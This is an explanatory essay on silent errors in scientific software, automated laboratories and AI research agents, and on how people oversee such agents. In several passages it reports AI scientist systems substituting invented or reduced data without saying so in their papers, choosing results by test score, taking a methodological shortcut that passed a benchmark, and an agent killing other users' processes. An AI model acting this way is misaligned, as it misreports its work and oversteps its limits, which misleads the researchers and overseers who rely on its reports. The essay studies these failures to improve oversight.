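In September 2001, Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves molecules across the membrane of a bacterium. The group used X-ray crystallography, in which researchers calculate a map of a protein's electrons from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. Small differences between paired measurements, called the anomalous signal, help distinguish the correct map from its mirror image. A program written in the laboratory reversed the sign of this signal, and the group built its structures from the wrong map.

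The usual statistics gave little warning. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* reproduced the mistake with data from two other proteins. On one measure of quality, the best solution for the first protein scored 73.5% with the correct sign and 73.6% with the reversed one. For the second protein, the scores were 64.8% and 64.3%. When the analysts fitted atoms to a reversed map, the result contained mirror images of the amino acids found in natural proteins, which was a clue to the error. But one of Chang's later MsbA structures had a resolution of only 4.2 ångströms, too coarse to show individual atoms, so this clue would have been hard to see.

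The error lasted just over five years. It came to light after work by another structural biologist, Kaspar Locher, cast doubt on one of the structures, according to *A Scientist's Nightmare* (Miller, 2006). In December 2006, Chang, Roth and colleagues withdrew three papers from *Science* (*Retraction*, 2006), and Chang's group reported that two papers in other journals also contained wrong structures. Chang told Gawrylewski, a reporter for *The Scientist*, that he had considered the software's interpretation as trustworthy as a social security number and "didn't question it then."

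Gawrylewski's *Retracted structures* reports that by then, other scientists had cited five of the group's papers on MsbA more than 720 times. The biochemist Gregory Petsko, quoted in Third Bit's *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007), wrote that other laboratories had spent those years interpreting their own data in terms of the wrong structures. Some could not publish results that contradicted the structures, and Petsko knew of at least one researcher whose grant application had failed for this reason. Other people's work was being judged against the wrong structures, so correct results looked like mistakes.

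### Gene names that became dates

A simpler fault occurs when someone opens a list of genes in Excel with its default settings, which convert some of the names to dates. SEPT1, a gene involved in cell division, becomes 1 September. Biologists first reported the problem in 2004, in the journal BMC Bioinformatics.

Twelve years later, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* measured how common these errors were. A program screened 35,175 Excel files that 18 journals had published alongside their articles between 2005 and 2015, and the researchers opened every file it flagged. They confirmed errors in 704 articles, or 19.6% of those with gene lists in Excel. Articles in Nature and Nature Genetics were among the worst affected. More influential journals tended to have more errors, perhaps because their articles came with more and larger datasets.

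Warnings evidently did little to stop Excel from turning gene names into dates, so the committees that name genes changed some of the names. The new human and mouse names don't have this problem, but names in other species still do. *Gene name errors*, a 2021 follow-up, tested all the gene names in a large public database and found that Excel converted 1,544 of them, from 104 groups of organisms.

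*Gene Updater* explains how the damage spreads. Researchers often feed a gene list into a tool that looks for biological processes that involve many of the listed genes. The tool doesn't recognise a date as a gene, so the gene drops out of the analysis. Other scientists may also reuse the published list. Nobody knows how many conclusions changed as a result, because the surveys counted damaged names rather than repeating the analyses. In some cases the researchers may have analysed an intact file and damaged only the copy they saved for publication.

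### A script that depended on file order

Chemists often identify a molecule by comparing its measured nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) signals with those they calculate for a proposed structure. In 2014, Willoughby, Hoye and colleagues published scripts for part of this calculation. The scripts combined results from many files and gave the right answer only if the computer listed the files in a particular order. Operating systems differ in how they order files, so the same data could give different answers on different computers.

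The fault went unreported for five years, until Bhandari Neupane and colleagues found it in 2019 while studying compounds from a cyanobacterium. ChemistryViews reports that they tested the scripts on Windows 10, Ubuntu 16 and two versions of macOS, and got incorrect results on Ubuntu and one of the macOS versions. They changed the scripts to sort the files first and to warn users of possible problems. The RRID registry, a catalogue of research tools, now lists the original scripts with a warning about the bug.

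Bhandari Neupane and colleagues thought the fault could affect a significant number of published articles. But authors seldom state which operating system they used, so readers can't tell which results to doubt. The group could only ask other chemists to check their own work.

Rerunning any of these three pipelines on the same computer would have reproduced its error. Someone found each error by comparing the output with something outside the pipeline, such as another group's protein structure, a list of real gene names or the same calculation on a different machine.

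### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, automates both experiments and their interpretation. Robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and measure the products with X-rays. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues originally claimed in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, a success rate of 71%, according to Chemistry World (2024).

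The laboratory uses X-ray diffraction to determine what it has made. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks. Machine-learning models identify candidate compounds from this pattern. A program then performs Rietveld refinement, adjusting a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern fits the measured one. If the target makes up no more than half the product, an algorithm chooses another recipe. A misread pattern can therefore affect later experiments as well as the final count.

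Mechanical faults in the A-Lab are easy to notice. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how a jammed rack or a spilled sample stops the work and alerts a sleeping graduate student. A misread X-ray pattern is harder to notice because it does not interrupt the work.

Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the analysis. He then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton to examine every compound. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes.

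| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fitted the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit was not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms had the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

The most common problem is mistaking a disordered crystal for an ordered one. Two metals such as magnesium and nickel occupy separate sets of positions in an ordered crystal but are scattered at random over the same positions in a disordered one. The A-Lab's target Mg₃NiO₄ was an ordered compound that should have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern lacked that peak and matched a disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists had studied for years.

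For other targets, the X-ray pattern was not enough to tell whether the product was the predicted material or a known one. The calculated pattern of one predicted oxide of tin, antimony and lead was almost identical to that of a known disordered version. Leeman and colleagues thought that this product and four similar ones were probably compounds reported in the 1980s. They argued that researchers who claim a new material must show that it fits the data and also rule out known materials that fit equally well.

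The laboratory's predictions and its X-ray readings also shared an assumption. In the corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) explain that the Materials Project, a database of calculated structures, represents every compound as ordered. The A-Lab chose its targets from this database and used the same structures to simulate the X-ray patterns it expected. Agreement between the prediction and the reading was therefore weak evidence that the atoms were ordered.

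Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many products with different compositions had identical X-ray patterns. A reviewer who compared the patterns might have suspected that the laboratory was making variants of the same material, but this is easy to miss when reviewing one product at a time.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat, the new evidence supported the claim that the products contained the right ingredients. However, a disordered compound can contain the same elements in the same proportions as an ordered one.

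Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* appeared in 2026, more than two years after the paper. It states that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers assessed the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%, and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

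The correction does not refute the main criticism, because the corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. The A-Lab performed fairly well by that standard, though many of its samples also contained substantial amounts of by-products. Leeman and colleagues asked whether the products were new and whether the evidence proved their structures. Their analysis was limited because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they did not claim that their alternative fits were definitive. But the A-Lab team has withdrawn the claim of scientific novelty, which had made the original result so striking.

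The same confusion has appeared elsewhere. Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that a supposedly novel compound from MatterGen, Microsoft's AI model for proposing materials, was a known disordered compound from the model's training data.

### Four tests of AI scientist systems

AI scientist systems automate a whole study. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and Sakana AI's The AI Scientist v2, for four faults that can make a machine-learning result look better than it is. They invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The task was new, so the systems could not have memorised answers from the internet.

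The first test examined how the systems choose benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers compare methods. Luo and colleagues offered 20 datasets of varying difficulty, gave them meaningless names and asked each system to choose four. In some runs they listed the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels with the scores listed, and 18% without them. Agent Laboratory's choices mostly did not depend on difficulty. In 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list.

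To test for data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model can't predict random reversals without access to those labels, so an accuracy well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would suggest leakage. They found none in either Agent Laboratory or The AI Scientist v2. But The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% in four of its 20 runs, because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs and didn't mention them in the resulting papers. A reader would have taken these scores for results on the original dataset.

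The third fault, metric misuse, is reporting whichever measure of success looks best. Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They then corrupted the test data so that one score fell further than the other. They found no sign that the systems deliberately hid the worse score, but the choices were still arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, but usually reported both when the colour measure came first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead.

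Both systems clearly failed the fourth test, which checked for selection after the fact. A researcher who tries several methods should choose between them using training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Otherwise luck inflates the result. If five methods guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, each should score about 50%, but the best of the five will score about 56% on average. Reporting only that score would make guessing look like a modest success, even though every calculation was correct.

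Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection mechanism sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on all their scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged. A mechanism that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same experiments.

| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
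|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

The reversed scores were artificial, so the test does not measure how much the systems exaggerate results in ordinary use. It also covered only two systems, both running on language models that are now old. A newer model might stop inventing data, but it would not necessarily fix the selection problem, which arises because the systems' design gives them access to test scores when they choose what to report.

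### The finished paper and the full record

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an automated reviewer could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A language model judged every project twice, once from the finished paper alone and once from the paper, traces and code.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with traces and code |
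|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% |
| Metric misuse | 49% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74% |

The reviewer did little better than chance when given only the paper. A paper that reports the best of five experiments can look exactly like one that reports the only experiment run, but the trace also contains the other four. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to require traces and code for research that AI systems conduct.

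Some of the contrast comes from how the researchers built the test. The systems rarely or never produced data leakage and metric misuse on their own, so the researchers planted these faults by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code and the traces. If they left the paper's text unchanged, no reader could have found the leak there. This is realistic, since a real leak may also leave no mark on the paper, but it means the size of the improvement depends partly on which faults the researchers chose to plant.

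Even with the full record, the reviewer missed 22% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects contained a fault, a reviewer with those error rates would flag about 78 faulty projects and 270 sound ones, so fewer than one warning in four would be correct. No human reviewers took part, and a person facing hundreds of pages of traces might do better or worse.

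### What scientists check in AI-written code

Most scientists who use AI for programming ask a chatbot for a piece of code rather than hand over a whole study, but they can still introduce an error without noticing. O'Brien (2025) interviewed early users for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* and warned that generated code might set the parameters of an analysis without the scientist's knowledge.

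*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 researchers who program, nearly all in the United States. Among those who used AI tools, the best predictor of how productive they felt was the number of lines of generated code they usually accepted at once (correlation 0.31). They also tended to feel more productive if they had less programming experience or used practices such as testing and code review less. Experience made less difference among people who used those practices a lot.

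O'Brien, Parker and colleagues suggest that scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than by how well they validate it. Their survey can't confirm this, because it measured neither actual productivity nor errors. The number of lines accepted explained only about 10% of the variation in productivity ratings, and some people rewrite much of the code they accept. Beginners may also feel more productive because the tools do help them most.

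The same survey asked AI users to describe one recent task and how they decided the result was acceptable. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 usable accounts.

| Check that the researcher described | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a graph | 16.2% |
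| Compared the result with a known or earlier one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2% |

Running the code is a good way to find errors that stop a program, but it can miss silent errors, which let the program finish. Data handling, which includes merging files, was the most common task, and 26 of the 121 people who described it mentioned no check other than running the code. Some researchers also checked less as the work became harder. One wrote that the more complicated the code gets, "the less I read it".

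People's confidence in their ability to evaluate the tool's output was not reliably related to the checks they described. It correlated more closely with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their ability to do the task without it (0.30). A supervisor therefore can't safely treat a colleague's confidence in a result as evidence that the colleague has tested it.

These accounts probably omit some checks, since respondents each described one task from memory and mentioned what seemed worth reporting. They also date from the summer of 2025, when most respondents used ChatGPT and only seven named Claude Code as their main tool. Someone who pastes code from a chatbot usually runs it and sees the output, whereas an agent can run the code itself and continue to the next step.

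A few respondents did use checks that could expose a silent error. One made two small files of invented data "for which the answer was easily determined" and ran the code on them. In the hospital study, the researcher could have done the same with ten made-up patients, a few with numbers that began with a zero. If the merge had returned fewer than ten, she would have found the fault before merging the real records. But she would have had to think to include the zeros, and she had no reason to if she assumed that every hospital writes its patient numbers the same way.

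## How researchers check the work of AI agents

An agent can finish an analysis before anyone looks at its code. Users can restrict an agent before a run, watch it during the run, or examine what it did afterwards. Two studies from 2026 describe what people do in practice.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex handle ordinary research tasks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, 12 used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers. Samir Passi took part in both studies, so they are not fully independent evidence where they agree.

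### Before the run

Users can restrict an agent in advance by limiting the folders it may open, the outside services it may contact or the computing time it may use. Some of the developers kept lists of forbidden actions, such as deleting certain files, and maintained a file of standing instructions for the agent. Others kept the default settings. Such restrictions work even if nobody is watching. In the hospital study, making the five original files read-only would protect them from a bad merge but would not make the merge correct.

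To improve the work, developers asked the agent for a plan and corrected it, because correcting a plan takes less effort than correcting finished code. They sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves, and they split large tasks into small ones that they could test separately.

Developers found it hard to know how much detail to give an agent. One gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. Given only that description, an agent might write a program for exactly that trip, whereas an experienced programmer would make the length of the break a setting. Developers could not always tell in advance which details an agent would fill in sensibly, and specifying everything could take longer than doing the task.

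The biology laboratory had the same difficulty. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, and a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for reading the data. Rachel, the project's supervisor (the names are pseudonyms), worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test and make the agent look more capable than it was. A researcher who only wants a correct analysis need not worry about this, but she still has to know the right method before she can include it in the prompt.

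Ryo, the lead researcher, compared a minimal prompt with a maximal one in a small experiment. He expected the agent to produce more output with the minimal prompt because it would have to explore more. Instead, the agent used more tokens (the units of text that determine the cost of a run) with the maximal prompt, and did slightly better. Detailed instructions may therefore cost more to run, as well as take more work to write.

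Instructions also can't prevent problems their author hasn't thought of. The researcher in the hospital study could not have warned an agent about the leading zeros, but she could have told it to report each hospital's patient count before and after the merge.

### During the run

The developers rarely watched their agents work. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it skimmed. The developers relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a run that took unusually long. When they spotted a mistake, correcting the agent mid-task often failed. One developer found it better to stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again.

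Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers skipped live monitoring because they had split their work into small tasks that agents finished quickly. If so, the habit was reasonable. An eight-hour analysis leaves much more time for an early error to spread, but it is also far harder to watch, because the person has to decide which log entries matter while new ones keep appearing.

The biology team did not watch the agent continuously either. Ryo used one intermediate plot to check whether an analysis still made biological sense. The task was to label each moment of a fruit fly's walk as "stance", when a leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is moving through the air. Tracking software had recorded the position of each leg tip in every video frame. The agent had to turn positions into speeds, smooth the speeds, and label the leg as swinging whenever its speed exceeded 20 millimetres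 per second. It also had to leave out periods when the fly was not walking, because a grooming fly moves its legs too.

Before looking at any labels, Ryo plots the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has already gone wrong, and the agent may have picked the wrong points on the body. This check takes seconds and depends on knowing how flies walk rather than reading code.

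Some errors don't show up in the plot. Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB, another programming language common in science, numbers them from one. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame. The code runs without an error message, the legs still alternate and the plot looks plausible.

Suppose a leg swings for ten frames and then stays on the ground for ten. Shifting the labels by one frame mislabels one frame at each change, or two in every 20. The leg still appears to swing half the time, so a summary of the whole walk would look right. But in a study of when the leg lifts, every lift would be off by one frame.

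A researcher could detect the shift by marking the same frame in the file of leg positions and the file of walking periods, letting the agent combine them, and checking whether the two marks still coincide. She might also find the error by reading the code, but only if she remembers that the two languages count differently.

### After the run

Another fly task asked an agent to compare the flies' speed with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly with a lot of tracking data to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the allowed tolerance and the benchmark counted it as correct. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how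 the agent had worked.

For example, suppose five flies average 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 millimetres per second. The group average is 10, and an agent that uses only the third fly will also report 10. If the fifth fly has the most data in the next video, the agent will report 14. The shortcut also hides how much the flies differ, because copies of one fly's speed do not vary, and this could make a result look far more certain than it is.

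Comparing the final number with the correct answer could not expose this error. A table with one row per fly would expose it, because rows would be missing or identical. The error would also show up in a test on invented data in which the fly with the most data moved much faster than the rest. The laboratory had a correct answer to compare with because it was running a benchmark. In ordinary research nobody knows the answer beforehand, so the method is often the main thing a reviewer can check.

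O'Brien and colleagues cite a study that observed 22 professional analysts checking analyses by AI. The analysts first asked what the tool had done, then checked whether the data made sense once something looked wrong. That order would work well for the case of the single fly, where the method was visibly wrong, but less well for the shifted frames, where the procedure sounds right and nothing looks wrong.

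Finding out what an agent did can require reading a very long log. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave trivia questions to a team of five agents that planned the work, wrote code, ran it, read files and browsed the web. One question asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and their log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. A question about baseball took 71 messages and 6,368 words.

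Both answers were wrong. Anyone who knew the right answer could have seen that at once, but would have had to search the log to find out why. Developers of such systems told Epperson and colleagues that they did this by saving all the messages to a text file and reading it afterwards. An agent's own explanation of its work is shorter than the log, but Passi and Singh warn that these are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

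### Shortcuts in reviewing code

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) argues that the slowest part of scientific programming is shifting from writing code to verifying it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found an agent's code slower to review than their own. Whenever they asked for a correction, they had to review the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts too.

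Several developers saved time by treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One had the agent run the tests and show the results, because results were easier to read than code. Another argued that if the tests captured everything the users wanted, nobody would need to look at the code.

A test shows only that the program gives the expected answer in the cases it covers. A test of the hospital merge that uses patient IDs 101, 102 and 103 will pass whether or not the program can handle leading zeros. If the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same mistaken assumption into both the program and the tests. Several developers acknowledged that checking an agent's work this way was only as reliable as the tests.

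Other shortcuts had similar weaknesses. Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Many skimmed summaries and lists of changes. Developers who lacked the knowledge to judge the code tended to trust it. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it looked right. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although agents built on similar models can make the same mistake.

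The developers took these shortcuts only in some of their work. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents work freely on prototypes. The interviews date from July and August 2025 and cover experienced developers at well-funded companies. They show which shortcuts such developers take but don't measure how many errors get through as a result.

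### An experiment with silent errors

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) measured how often people catch a coding agent's silent errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each used an agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's first solutions was correct, one visibly failed the supplied checks, and one contained an error that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

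One task was to work out what a member owed after charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants resolved the silent error in 28 of the 71 usable tasks that had one, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task, so the overall figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. The researchers also recorded how far each participant got in checking.

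| Stage that the participant reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors without going through all these stages, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop came between the first two stages. In most of those cases, people reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, they had evidence of the error on the screen and did not recognise it. Nearly all participants already checked the work, so reminding them to check would have helped little. They needed to work out what could be wrong.

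Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had failed. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%) of the 43 failed tasks with a rating, and their ratings were only slightly higher when they had fixed the error. Confidence was also a poor indicator of checking in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen people who caught one silent error and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the task in which they caught the error. For a supervisor, asking a colleague whether she checked an analysis more or less carefully than usual may be more informative than asking how sure she is.

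Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the error and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. When they caught it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Taking longer may have helped them find errors, but finding an error also creates more work, so the difference does not show that slower checking would have caught more. The time spent not typing does suggest that counting clicks and keystrokes would be a poor way to tell who is paying attention.

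Skill in Python mattered more than experience with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed long tasks to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Success rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between the rounds, participants learned how their first three solutions had turned out. They were no more likely to make an extra check in the second round, but they chose better checks and interpreted the results better. The feedback may have taught them how to check, or they may simply have learned that the tasks contained traps, as one participant said he suspected. Practice may have helped too.

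A visible failure may also have made participants more careful, but only briefly. When a silent error came in the task directly after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they resolved one of 11 (9%). Only six people contributed to the second figure, so one or two unusually weak programmers could have affected it a great deal, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants resolved about four in ten silent errors, whether the error came before or after that round's visible failure. If the brief effect is real, researchers may read output closely just after a pipeline crashes but soon go back to skimming.

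These rates do not measure how often people miss errors in their own work. A third of the tasks contained a silent error, far more than a user of a good agent would expect, and people usually miss more errors when errors are rare. On the other hand, mistakes in the experiment had no real consequences, and one participant said that the low stakes had reduced his effort. The participants also knew nothing about the data beyond a short description, whereas a researcher who knew the data might notice that a hospital was missing.

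### What staff watch in an automated laboratory

In an automated laboratory, staff have to watch materials and machines as well as code. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework, notes that a trained chemist recognises the signs of a reaction about to run out of control and a biologist notices contamination. Other staff may spot failing equipment before it breaks. When these people leave the room, sensors and software have to detect the same problems. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, add that young scientists who start out in automated laboratories may never learn, for example, how a pipette feels when something is wrong. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure this loss.

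Some faults stop the work, so staff soon learn of them. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) staged three examples in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*: a robot that halted while moving a vial, a vial holder missing at the start of a run, and a vial dropped by the robot. People cleared the faults by steering the robot arm remotely. Such faults are hard to avoid because many laboratories program their robots to expect every object in an exact position.

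Other faults don't stop the robot. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on liquid-handling robots, describes protocols that are valid code but wrong for the biological test, and transfers that fail without appearing in the robot's log. A large experiment has too many wells (the small compartments that hold the samples) for a person to inspect each one.

### How often staff step in

A laboratory's count of human interventions depends on which kinds it includes. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for computational materials research, separates corrections that researchers make once and then build into the system from decisions they must make in every run. One correction stopped the agent from killing other users' processes. The recurring decisions include setting the research goal and choosing when to stop.

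Suppose a laboratory makes 20 one-time corrections during its first run and three decisions in every run. The first run needs 23 interventions, but ten runs need 50 in total, an average of five each. The average will keep falling towards three as long as new runs don't produce new kinds of fault. An average over many similar runs may therefore be a poor guide to how much attention a new type of experiment will need.

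Robots can also learn from corrections. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites a robot system that stored people's corrections and reused them. The system, which was not used with laboratory instruments, went from asking people 4.67 questions per trial to 0.83. Fewer questions save the supervisor time, but the number would also fall if the robot stopped asking questions that it should ask.

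In LabApprentice, an agent controls a robot arm that pours, heats and measures. A human operator refills and swaps vessels, changes cables and checks the bench when the agent asks. After each step, the agent must record the presumed outcome before it reads the balance, camera or other instrument that could contradict that record. During a four-hour procedure to make a gel, the agent had the arm continue as if it were holding a lid, but camera images showed the lid lying on the bench. The agent then had the arm pick it up again. A measurement of the finished gel might have shown that something had gone wrong, but not at which step.

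After each run, the operator still decides whether the run met its targets, using the instrument records and the agent's own checks. The researchers choose in advance which instrument checks each step, so a fault that none of those instruments can detect would be missed.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026), another system for automated experiments, is designed to request human help less often. After most unexpected faults, such as a sensor that stops responding, it restarts the experiment by itself. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, it waits for a person. It also refuses requests to set up equipment during an experiment, so that people and the robot never work in the same space at the same time. With these rules, staff know when to respond to a fault the software has detected, but an error it doesn't detect would not trigger them.

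### An agent with approved limits

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which researchers approve a series of measurements at once instead of one by one. They tested it on a search for the chemical that best converts a starting material into a dye. People prepared 28 wells with different mixtures. The agent chose the order in which to measure them and interpreted the results from an instrument that separates the substances in a sample and identifies them by mass.

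The agent could not submit any measurement until a researcher had switched on its permission to act. For the main measurement campaign, the researcher also approved the goal, the method, the wells the agent could use, the amount of sample per injection and the maximum number of injections. Within these limits, the agent could work without asking again. The 11 single measurements it had made before this approval did not count towards the maximum. The longest stretch without a message from a researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

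Separate software checked each request before it reached the instrument. The agent made 465 tool calls in all, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests. One refusal stopped the agent from starting a measurement before the researcher had given permission. The other 11 requests were duplicates or came when the instrument was busy or its queue was full. The agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed the injection limit. The trial therefore showed that the checks could prevent scheduling problems, but it barely tested whether they would stop an agent that tried to exceed its limits.

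About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to change an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval process. The change was harmless, but it showed that the limits could change without a new approval. Because every well would be measured, the agent also no longer had to decide which ones to leave out, which was one of the judgements the system was meant to make.

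Limits on measurements do not show whether the agent has interpreted them correctly, and misinterpretation was the main problem at the A-Lab. Liu and colleagues therefore had three organic chemists review the agent's identification of the dye, and made a reference sample, which produced the same signals. A separate analysis of the data supported the agent's choice of the best chemical. The agent had correctly flagged two wells as probable failed transfers. The 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message do not include the time experts spent on these checks after the run.

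A proposed reaction can also be within the approved limits and still be dangerous, since the software checks only which actions reach the instrument. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so the trial does not show whether a researcher who noticed a problem could have halted the work in time.

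## What helps supervisors notice, understand and take over

Approving a whole campaign at once spared the dye researcher many small decisions but did not check the chemistry. Other remedies have similar limits. A measure that keeps people alert may not help them understand what they see, and practising a skill to maintain it takes time from other work. Few remedies have been tested well in research computing, and many of the best figures come from studies of students running simulated machines.

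### Leaving the choice of action to a person

Supervisors lose track of a process more easily when they no longer choose its actions, so a designer can have the machine analyse the situation and leave the choice of response to a person. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder that compared two aids for pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. One reported whether the ice was on the wings or the tail, and the other also recommended a response. Either aid improved the pilots' decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than with no aid, especially if it had also recommended a response.

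Manzey and his co-authors then ran their own experiment, in which 56 engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. One aid diagnosed faults, a second also listed the repairs, and a third carried out the repairs once the student agreed. A fourth group worked without an aid. Only students who had used the third aid had trouble going back to manual work, so doing some of the work themselves seems to have protected the other students' ability to take over. But all three aids, even the one that only diagnosed faults, led students to check too little and follow wrong diagnoses.

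In an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, however, people whose aid acted by itself unless they vetoed it coped better when the aid failed completely, apparently because they had spent longer checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that the veto had a fixed time limit, so the groups worked under different time pressure.

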